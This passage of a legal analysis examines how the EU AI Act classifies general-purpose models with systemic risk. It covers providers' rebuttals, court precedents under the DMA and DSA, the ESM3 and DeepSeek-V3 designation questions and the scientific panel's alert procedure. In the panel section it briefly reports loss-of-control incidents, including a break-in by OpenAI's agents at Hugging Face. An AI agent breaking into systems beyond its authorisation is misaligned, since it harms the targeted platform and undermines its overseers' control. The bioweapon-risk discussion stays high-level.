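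Ribera Martínez finds it unclear whether a single argument must meet the standard by itself or whether the Commission should weigh all the arguments together. The General Court said that ByteDance's arguments fell short whether taken individually or together. An AI provider would face the same uncertainty if it had several moderately good arguments, such as a dated training method, middling benchmark scores and few users.

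ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*. Its lawyers argued at the hearing that the lower court had in effect made it prove that TikTok wasn't dominant, when it should only have had to justify a deeper investigation, according to Courthouse News' *TikTok tells Europe's top court it isn't Big Tech royalty*. Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the judges, disagreed in an opinion on 15 October 2026 and recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and should rule within months, according to *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

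Schrepel (2026) goes through Biondi's reasoning in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. In Biondi's view, a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling", with no weaknesses that are easy to spot. If they meet that standard, he thinks the Commission must open an investigation, even though the DMA uses the word "may". He also thinks the company must submit all its evidence with the notification and can't add any later.

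Schrepel objects that this standard has no basis in earlier competition law. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. In ordinary EU antitrust cases, the authority has to prove its case, and a company may bring new evidence to court. His objection is weaker for the AI Act, which isn't competition law, but the standard may not fully apply, because the Act doesn't contain the phrase "manifestly call into question", from which the General Court derived it. Under Article 52, the provider has to "demonstrate" that there is no systemic risk, which sounds stricter.

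The AI Act also has no equivalent of the DMA's market investigation, which the Commission can use to examine a rebuttal that is strong but not conclusive. Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a rebuttal that is both poorly substantiated and unproven, but it isn't clear what the Commission should do with one that is well substantiated and still unproven. It could ask the provider for more documents before deciding, which the provider would probably welcome because it would have test results by then.

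### Disputes over counting under the Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates how online services deal with illegal and harmful content. A platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, is a "very large online platform" with additional duties, including some on systemic risks. A platform can't avoid this status by showing that it is harmless, so companies have disputed the user counts or the threshold itself.

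The Commission designated Zalando, a German online fashion shop, in April 2023 on the basis of more than 83 million users, a count Zalando disputed. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other companies, and only the sale of other companies' goods makes it an online platform under the DSA. It estimated from the value of the sales that about 30 million people used that part. On 3 September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission. Zalando couldn't tell which of its 83 million users had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission could assume that all of them had (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*).

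Zalando announced an appeal and, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025), said that its curated selection of products poses no systemic risks. Under the AI Act, that argument could at least be the start of a rebuttal.

In a more recent case, a company corrected its figures too late. Technius, which runs the adult site Stripchat, reported about 31 million users after subtracting 49% from its number of unique visitors for people who left after viewing one page. The Commission thought the visitor count already excluded most of these people, so it dropped the deduction and arrived at about 62 million. Technius later changed its method and got 37 million for the same period, which would have put it below the threshold.

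The General Court upheld the designation on 14 October 2026, as The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports. The judges assessed the decision on the data the Commission had at the time, so the later correction didn't help the company. The Commission could reject the company's method if it gave sufficient reasons, and it didn't have to clean up the data itself. The law prescribes no counting method, but the judges didn't consider that a breach of legal certainty.

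These rulings would matter to an AI company that disputes its compute figure. Providers don't have to count failed experiments, but if a company's records don't separate them from its main run, the Zalando ruling suggests that the Commission could count everything. The Stripchat ruling suggests that the Commission wouldn't have to redo a poor estimate. But platforms get their status from a decision, while an AI model gets it automatically when it meets the condition. A company that later found that its model had never passed 10^25 FLOP could therefore argue that the presumption had never applied.

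Amazon, whose online shop the Commission also designated in April 2023, challenged the threshold instead. It argued that Article 33(1) of the DSA, which contains the criteria, was itself illegal, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Case analysis CJEU Amazon T-367/23* (2026). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025) announced on 19 November 2025 that the General Court had dismissed the case. The consumer organisation BEUC (2025), which intervened in support of the Commission, said the judges accepted that the DSA could interfere with Amazon's fundamental rights but found the interference justified. Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to SpaceDaily's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

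An AI company could challenge the 10^25 figure in the same way. It could cite the outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that recommended a threshold ten times higher. But EU judges usually give legislators wide discretion in setting thresholds. The AI Act also lets a provider contest the presumption in an individual case, which makes a fixed number easier to defend.

### Going to court

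A company can bring an action for annulment before the General Court within two months and ten days of learning of a Commission decision. For a systemic-risk model, that decision could be a designation or, most likely, the rejection of a rebuttal. This is a further reason for a provider to submit a rebuttal, because the compute presumption alone produces no decision to challenge. If the Commission never answers, the provider can formally call on it to decide and then bring a separate action for failure to act.

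If the judges annul a decision, the Commission has to reconsider the matter in light of the ruling. In a rebuttal case, it would have to reassess the provider's arguments, and it could reject them again for better reasons. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

The General Court took much longer in most of the platform cases than it did for ByteDance:

| Service | Designated | General Court ruled | Time | Result |
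|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (DMA) | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 months | Upheld |
| Zalando (DSA) | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 months | Upheld |
| Amazon Store (DSA) | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 months | Upheld |
| Messenger and Marketplace (DMA) | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 months | Messenger upheld, Marketplace annulled |
| App Store and iOS (DMA) | September 2023 | July 2026 | 34 months | Upheld |

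ByteDance's case moved faster because the General Court agreed to an expedited procedure, for which ByteDance gave up some of its arguments. Even so, its appeal was still pending more than three years after the designation, and an AI company may release several new models in that time.

A court challenge doesn't suspend the duties. To pause them, the company must ask for interim relief, a temporary order that stops the decision from taking effect. It must show that its case is arguable at first sight and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final ruling. The judges also weigh its interests against the public's. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, asked for interim relief in November 2023, claiming that its duties under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would cause such harm and hinder innovation. The General Court refused on 9 February 2024, about a month before the duties took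 effect. A TikTok spokesperson told Euronews that the company had taken steps to comply before the deadline (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*).

An AI provider would probably find it hard to get its Article 55 duties suspended while a court hears its challenge. Most of those duties cost money, and EU judges rarely regard financial loss as irreparable. The provider might have a better chance of suspending a demand for secret information about its model, because disclosure cannot be undone.

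### The limits of judicial review

The judges in the platform cases could check most of the figures, yet the two sides' user counts were still far apart, at 83 million against 30 million for Zalando and 62 million against 31 million for Stripchat. A model's capability is much harder to measure. Suppose our company says that its finished model scores well below the leaders on ten benchmarks. The Commission replies that the benchmarks don't measure the ability to find software vulnerabilities, where the model does well. Both could be right about the tests and still disagree about the risk.

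EU judges interpret the law themselves and check whether the facts are accurate. On complex technical assessments, they generally defer to the Commission unless it made a manifest error, a mistake so plain that no reasonable authority could have reached the same conclusion. They also check whether the Commission considered the relevant evidence, heard the company and explained its reasons.

Meta's successful challenge to the designation of Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods on Facebook, shows how a company can win under this kind of review. The Commission had looked only at data from the three years before the designation. According to PwC's *Digital Markets Act*, the judges held that it should also have considered changes that Meta made at the end of July 2023, about five weeks before the decision. They also found that the Commission had not explained its reasoning well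 enough for Meta or the court to follow. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced the ruling on 3 June 2026. The ruling had little practical effect because the Commission had already agreed to lift the Marketplace designation in April 2025, as Channels Television's *EU Court Hands Meta Partial Win Over Tech Rules* (2026) reports.

The Marketplace ruling is the most useful precedent for our company. If the Commission decided on the rebuttal in June 2027, the company could use the ruling to argue that the Commission had to consider test results from April. Biondi argues that all the evidence must come with the notification, but he was writing about a law under which companies notify figures for past years. An AI provider may have to notify before its model exists, so the case for accepting later evidence is much stronger.

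The courts are also likely to hear more from companies that want to leave the class than from people who think the Commission let a company out too easily. A rival company or a campaign group would have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult. Member states don't have to show this and could challenge a decision to accept a rebuttal, if they heard about it. The judges also held Apple's actions over iMessage inadmissible, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026), presumably because the Commission had never designated that service.

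## ESM3 and DeepSeek-V3: designating models below the compute threshold

The European Commission can classify an AI model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) of the AI Act allow this if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative (*ex officio*) or after an alert from the scientific panel. The legislators intended these individual decisions to complement the threshold, according to Recital 111.

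The Act doesn't say how the Commission should find models to consider designating. Once it had found one, it would probably ask the provider for documents, let the provider comment, and explain its decision in writing. Meta got the Marketplace designation annulled partly because of the Commission's poor reasoning.

ESM3 and DeepSeek-V3 show where designating a model below the compute threshold could go wrong. ESM3, a protein design model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, may not be general-purpose at all. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is clearly general-purpose, so the dispute is about whether it was capable enough to be classified as having systemic risk.

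### The Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

| Criterion | How the Commission could measure it |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Count them if the model is public, otherwise ask the provider |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | The provider can count tokens, but there is no agreed measure of quality |
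| (c) Training compute, or a combination of variables such as estimated cost, time and energy use | The hardware-based and architecture-based formulas, or cloud and electricity bills |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text to image, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each, and specific types such as biological sequences | The types are obvious from using the model, but each would need its own tests to set a threshold |
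| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its access to tools | Standard benchmarks, plus trials in which the model works through long tasks with software tools |
| (f) High impact on the EU market through reach, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | The provider's customer records |
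| (g) Number of registered end users | Account records, though many people use a model through another company's product |

Annex XIII sets no weights and no minimum number of criteria, and recital 111 says only that the Commission should base its decision on an "overall assessment". The threshold of 10,000 business users is low for an economy with tens of millions of businesses, but reaching it creates a presumption only about market impact. The Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria, which it can amend by delegated act.

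### Putting numbers on capability and reach

Studies by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre propose ways to measure two of these criteria. For capability, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) collects the scores of 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH level 5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

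They put the scores on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. They treated this combination, which accounted for 69% of the variation, as a measure of general capability.

A model's score is 3.27 times its GPQA Diamond result, plus 2.60 times its MMLU-Pro result, plus 2.30 times its MATH level 5 result, plus 1.98 times its HumanEval result, minus 5.25. Each result is expressed as a fraction, so 76% correct is 0.76. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the cut-off is 0.99.

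Dropping any one benchmark changes the ranking little, but the cut-off depends entirely on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o for illustration and thought that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring reach by counting the people who interact with a model directly. Companies that host models for many users, whether or not they developed the models, would report each month how many people had sent each model more than a set number of requests. Hosts with few users would be exempt. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. The paper suggests reach should matter only when a model has millions of users, a much stricter standard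 than the Act's 10,000 businesses.

The paper rejects two easier ways to measure use, because download counts are a poor guide to it and survey respondents often don't know which model they are using. The regulator must therefore rely on company reports, and the paper doesn't settle whether the Act lets the regulator demand them.

In 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because of its reach, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. That figure covers a service whose underlying models OpenAI changes often. Under the AI Act, the Commission would need a separate count for each model.

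### The case for designating ESM3

ESM3 learned patterns in the amino acid sequences, three-dimensional structures and functions of proteins. A user enters what they know about a protein and the model fills in the rest, so it can propose proteins that don't exist in nature. EvolutionaryScale made it in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the other two are available only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

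*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce the risk that the model helps someone make a biological weapon. The paper divides an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon.

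Small improvements in several steps can together make an attack much more likely to succeed. If an attacker has to succeed at every step and the steps are independent, a tool that makes four of them 1.5 times as likely to succeed makes the whole attack 1.5^4, or about five, times as likely to succeed. This argument conflicts with a 2025 review by Peppin and colleagues, which found that current biological tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

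The harder part of their argument is showing that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Other software can clearly build on it, as the definition requires. It also does several distinct tasks, including generating sequences, predicting structures and labelling functions. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), should count as showing significant generality. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters.

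The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's summary, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these types of data because it thinks no others give a model such a wide range of capabilities. Its examples of models that are not general-purpose include one trained to model physical systems.

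Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 falls outside the guidelines but could fit the Act. They rely mainly on two Annex XIII criteria, modality (the annex names biological sequences) and state-of-the-art performance in protein design. The case is weaker on the other criteria because the reported training compute is about a tenth of the threshold, the 771 billion training tokens are far fewer than large language models use, and ESM3, as a specialist tool, probably has few registered users.

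They propose four remedies, which can be combined:

- The Commission reads "general-purpose" broadly and designates ESM3.
- It revises the guidelines, for example to include models that do many tasks within one scientific field.
- The legislators amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model that isn't general-purpose.
- The EU uses other laws, such as export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed Biotech Act.

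They prefer the first two together.

### Objections to designating ESM3

Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this doesn't help to show that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The mention is still relevant to large language models, which can also read and write protein or DNA sequences.

It is also unclear whether many protein tasks amount to a "wide range". *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a test that measures generality across four cognitive domains, including comprehension and logical reasoning. ESM3 can't be evaluated with such tests, or with any of the four benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues used, because it doesn't process ordinary language. So it is hard to say what its capabilities would be "equivalent" to. In court, the Commission couldn't rely on the judges'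 usual deference to technical assessments, because the meaning of "general-purpose" is a question of law.

Qureshi and colleagues also seem to have attached the compute figure to the wrong version. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest model. The Commission's approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives only 6.5 × 10^21 for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. For the 98-billion-parameter version it gives 4.5 × 10^23, and a few passes over the same data would explain the difference. The figure almost certainly belongs to the largest model. If so, the smallest model, which anyone can download, is probably below even the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, and the case for designation wrongly combines its openness with the largest model's compute.

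There is also little evidence that ESM3 is dangerous. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, based on ESM3's documentation and not validated by experiment. Their chain also combines practical obstacles, such as getting materials and a laboratory, into a single step. EvolutionaryScale says it removed viral sequences and some toxins from the training data of the downloadable version. A skilled user could try to restore the missing knowledge with further training, but that takes more expertise than downloading the model.

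Designation might also come too late to help. EvolutionaryScale released the small model in 2024, so it has until August 2027 to comply, and it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The duties would have more effect on the next protein model than on this one, so revising the guidelines is the more useful remedy.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test of the rule

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, before the rules on general-purpose models applied. Its technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters. Only about 37 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, because V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses a different part of itself for different inputs. Counting the active ones,

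6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the threshold. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of it, as in the notification example, the total is 4.0 × 10^24.

Both figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, which the Commission's guidelines also exclude. They depend on DeepSeek's account of the training, because outsiders can count the parameters in the published model but not the tokens used to train it. However, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with this design, three times what it reported.

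In the ranking by Hobbhahn and colleagues, V3 came fifth of 33, behind three of OpenAI's reasoning models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 55% | 66% | 88% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about twelve times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3 and did worse on all four tests. The ranking is only a demonstration, with obvious errors. It lists Meta's small Llama 2 7B at 73% on the hard mathematics problems, the same as OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek's stronger reasoning model, R1, came 31st because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. But one bad measurement wouldn't explain V3's lead over Llama 3.1 405B on all four tests.

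People read DeepSeek-V3 as a test of the compute threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites several writers who thought that gains in efficiency and reinforcement learning had undermined the threshold before anyone applied it. This is a fair criticism of compute as a measure of capability, but a weaker criticism of the Act, because legislators created designation for models that the threshold misses.

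Annex XIII would have given the Commission a reasonable case for designating V3. The model had more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B and about as much training data, and its benchmark scores were near the top. Its reach would have been harder to prove. DeepSeek's app became very popular in January 2025, but some national authorities acted against it, and other companies could host the model because DeepSeek had published it.

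Timing would have made V3 difficult to designate, because the Commission couldn't designate any model before August 2025, eight months after V3's release. V3 would still have qualified if the reference model had been GPT-4o, but not if it had been a model at the level of o1-preview, which scored 2.79. A model can stop being among the best before the Commission reaches a decision, and V3 is now far behind the leaders.

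DeepSeek's next models also stayed below the threshold. DeepSeek made R1, released in January 2025, by training V3 further. If that further training was about 20% of R1's total compute, as Erben and colleagues report, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. V3.1, released in August 2025, added 840 billion tokens of pre-training, or roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek could argue that V3.1 has until August 2027 to comply, because the Commission treats later training as part of the original model. A successor would need about three times V3's compute to cross the threshold, which would require DeepSeek to notify the Commission.

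### Whether the Commission must also show a risk

Hacker and colleagues argue that even if V3 had matched the most advanced models, that would not have been enough to classify it as posing systemic risk. In their view, high-impact capabilities are necessary, but the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would be classified as posing systemic risk even though it endangered nobody.

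The Act's wording mostly supports classifying a model on its capabilities alone. Article 51(1) says that a model "shall be classified" as having systemic risk if it meets either condition, and point (a) mentions only high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 likewise treats such capabilities as enough. The legislators seem to have assumed that capability brings risk unless the provider proves otherwise, which the provider of a model with strong safeguards could try to do in a rebuttal.

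The disagreement determines who has to produce the evidence. If Hacker and colleagues are right, the Commission must show a risk before it designates a model. On the other reading, it could rely on the seven criteria, none of which measures harm directly. It would be safer for the Commission to identify a specific risk anyway, because Article 52(4) refers to designating a model "as presenting systemic risks".

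Such a risk also has to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read that:

- **The kind of risk must be new.** This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **The level of risk must be clearly higher.** A model qualifies if it gives an attacker much more help than less advanced models do.
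- **The risk must come from an ability that the most advanced models have,** even if weaker models share it. Writing text would count, so large-scale discrimination could too.

They would prefer the third reading but think the second is the law, partly because recital 110 says that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities. On the second reading, the Commission would have had to show that V3, now an older model itself, was markedly more dangerous than the models before it. That reading suits ESM3 better if ESM3 makes designing a pathogen easier than earlier tools did, but the Commission would first have to find that ESM3 is general-purpose.

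The same dispute affects popular models of moderate ability. Röttger and colleagues think that their main risk is bias, such as a political slant that shifts the views of millions of users a little at a time. They believe this harm is less severe than the harm expected from dangerous capabilities, but is almost certainly happening already. If high-impact capabilities are always necessary, the Commission can't designate a model because of this risk alone, and the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) add little.

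Hacker and colleagues think the law is wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. Their examples of harm from ordinary models include image generators that produce fake nude pictures of real people. They would remove that link from the definition of systemic risk and state separately which models are subject to the Article 55 duties. Legislators could still use a compute threshold to assign those duties, to spare small companies or to focus enforcement, without implying that models below it are harmless.

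### What the Commission has published

The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model under the AI Act by early October 2026. It is hard to be certain without the public list, but a designated provider would have had good reason to disclose the designation or challenge it in court.

The Commission doesn't seem to have published a method for applying Annex XIII. Its guidelines explain in detail how to count compute but set no benchmark scores or weights for a designation. Its 2024 questions and answers mention reach, scalability and scaffolding but give no thresholds for them. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects its outside studies to inform the Commission's work, but they don't represent the Commission's position. A company with an efficient model just below 10^25 FLOP can calculate that it has no duty to notify on compute grounds, but it can't predict whether the Commission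 will designate the model anyway.

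## The scientific panel's alerts

Companies have little reason to report an efficient model just below the compute threshold, so the AI Act relies partly on the scientific panel to notice such models and alert the AI Office.

### The members

The Commission chooses the members after an open call. *Article 68*, the provision that created the panel (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires them to have expertise in AI and be independent of providers. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 people, who serve for two years, can be reappointed and may not send a substitute.

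In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), the Commission asked applicants for a PhD or equivalent experience, and for expertise in at least one of eight fields. These include model testing, cyberattacks, loss of control and the measurement of training compute.

At least four fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which take part in the EU's single market. Each of these countries gets at least one member, if it has a qualified applicant, and at most three. Between two equally qualified candidates, the Commission prefers the one from the under-represented gender.

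According to the European Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members come from these countries, one more than the minimum. Seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, have three members each, so the cap may well have kept out some strong applicants. Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 come from eight countries, including Canada, China, Ukraine and the United States. Most of the 60 work in universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal to measure high-impact capabilities with four benchmarks, is also on the panel.

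The panel recommends a chair and a vice-chair from among its members, and the Commission appoints them. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has three members on the panel, according to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced*. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, from Belgium.

### Independence from companies and from the Commission

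Applicants and members may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban starts on the day they apply, so someone who left an AI company a month earlier is eligible. But applicants must declare the past five years of jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory board seats and research funding, including funding for their institution. They must also declare larger investments and any relevant interests of close relatives. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

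The ban could be a problem for academics, because a university that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is a provider. The qualification about affecting independence may allow staff at such universities to serve.

These rules separate the panel from companies, but it is much less separate from the Commission, which chooses the members and provides the secretariat through the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre. The secretariat also proposes the panel's rules of procedure and has to agree to them. However, Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and they can start work on an alert without asking the Commission.

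One panel member may also work for the AI Office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become the office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission's list of panel members still included him in November 2026. If he holds both roles, he could vote for an alert and then advise the AI Office on how to respond to it. The secretariat is responsible for managing such conflicts.

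### From a suspicion to a decision

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the scientific panel issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk (point (b)). This standard is a much lighter burden than the one on a provider that submits a rebuttal.

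Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used, and releases it in January 2027 without notifying the Commission. A few panel members test the model and find that it matches the market leaders.

1. The members draft an alert. It needs the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the reasons for the alert. They can add anything else they think relevant, including their own test results.
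2. If they want evidence from outsiders, three members can ask for a hearing. The chair may then have the secretariat organise one, and the Commission publishes the conclusions.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so 31 people have to support it. The panel can set more specific rules, including a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing.
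4. The panel sends the alert through a secure online channel on 2 February. It can later correct or withdraw it.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert, until 16 February. On 12 February it asks for more detail about the tests, and the panel replies on 26 February. The alert only counts as complete on that day, so the deadline moves to 12 March.
6. The AI Office decides whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which cover information requests, evaluations and requests for measures such as restricting the model. It has to inform the AI Board before it does.
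7. If the AI Office acts, the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. If it does not, it closes the alert.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it does not have to. It also does not have to explain a decision not to act. The Implementing Regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses to request information for the panel, but has no such rule for closing an alert.

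The two weeks apply only to the decision to investigate, not to a designation under Article 52. Designation is also not among the measures that keep an alert open. On a literal reading, if an alert were convincing enough to make an investigation unnecessary, the AI Office would have to close it and then designate the model.

### An apparent mistake in Article 52(4)

The European Commission's current text of Article 52(4) allows a designation after an alert under "Article 90(1), point (a)", which covers concrete risks. One would expect an alert that a model meets the classification conditions to lead to a designation, but such an alert falls under point (b).

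The reference is probably a slip. *Recital 113*, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that might need to be classified as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 163* provides for follow-ups to alerts on either ground. Article 51(1)(b) also refers to alerts without limiting them to one ground.

Other provisions on the panel are carelessly worded too. An alert must include the contact point of the provider of the model "with systemic risk", even though the model may not have been classified yet. Article 91(3), as adopted, refers to the panel's tasks under Article 68(2), but that paragraph covers the members' qualifications, and the tasks are in Article 68(3). Article 68h of a February 2024 draft already listed the two grounds for an alert in their present order, so the mistake in Article 52(4) didn't come from a last-minute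 swap.

The text can be read as containing no mistake. An alert about the classification conditions could lead to a designation under Article 52(1), which covers models that nobody has notified, and an alert about a concrete risk could lead to a designation under Article 52(4). This reading fits Recital 113, which mentions alerts straight after models that providers have failed to notify. But it would make a concrete risk the trigger for a decision based on Annex XIII, whose criteria don't measure harm.

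The kind of alert makes little difference to the Commission, because Article 52(4) also lets it act on its own initiative, using the facts from the alert. It would be wise for the Commission to state in its decision that it is acting on its own initiative, since a provider could otherwise argue in court that the alert was of the wrong kind.

A provider can ask for a reassessment only if its model was designated under Article 52(4). Of two companies with similar models, one could therefore have this right and the other not, depending on which paragraph the Commission used.

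The panel could avoid the problem by citing both grounds in one alert, but it would need more than benchmark scores to show a concrete risk.

### The panel's first six months

Article 68 has applied since 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. The Commission opened its call for experts on 16 June 2025 and closed applications on 14 September, according to its press release *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). It announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties began, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

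The panel's power to send alerts began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, so the delay didn't prevent any alerts. But the AI Office had no panel to advise it on classification when the first notifications were due.

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of models, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. They also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

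In mid-November, the chair and vice-chair met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, a separate body for companies, civil society and academia. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they discussed how the three bodies could work together.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a morning of updates on the AI Office's first enforcement actions, when members could also propose topics. In the afternoon, they discussed the scope of the panel's first work in five areas:

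- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

The panel was thus still defining its projects almost six months after its appointment.

No qualified alert appears to be public as of late November 2026. The panel may have sent one in confidence, because the rules require the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but don't mention alerts by name. They also allow exceptions to publication for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, because the AI Office already knew about them and can request information without an alert. A model that the AI Office has overlooked would be a better test of the alert system.

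### Evidence, tests and pay

Panel members have no special access to models. They can test whatever is available to the public, which is a lot for a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose parameters anyone can download. For a model that a company keeps in-house, they depend on the AI Office.

The panel can request documents from a company only through a rapporteur, a member the Commission has put in charge of a task. The rapporteur needs the backing of a third of the members, and must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then decides whether the Commission should ask the company for the documents.

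| What members want | Support needed, out of 60 | Who decides next | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hearing | 3 | The chair | None |
| Documents from a provider | 20 | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete request |
| A response to an alert | 31 | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert |

Even if the company hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see them, and only for a limited time. All three must first promise to use the documents only for the stated purpose and explain how they will protect them. If an alert depended on these documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would not have seen the evidence. The rapporteur would have to persuade those members without revealing secrets, which could be hard if the evidence is a single internal test.

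The Commission appoints the rapporteur, so members who start an alert on their own initiative may not have one. They would then have to ask for one before they could request any documents.

The panel can't order tests either. Only the AI Office can evaluate a model under the Act, after consulting the AI Board, although the Commission may appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

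Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks only if the model is already classified as having systemic risk. The Office could evaluate the model in our example only to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, and only if the provider's answers to an information request were not enough. The alert would therefore probably lead first to a request for documents, and to tests months later, if at all.

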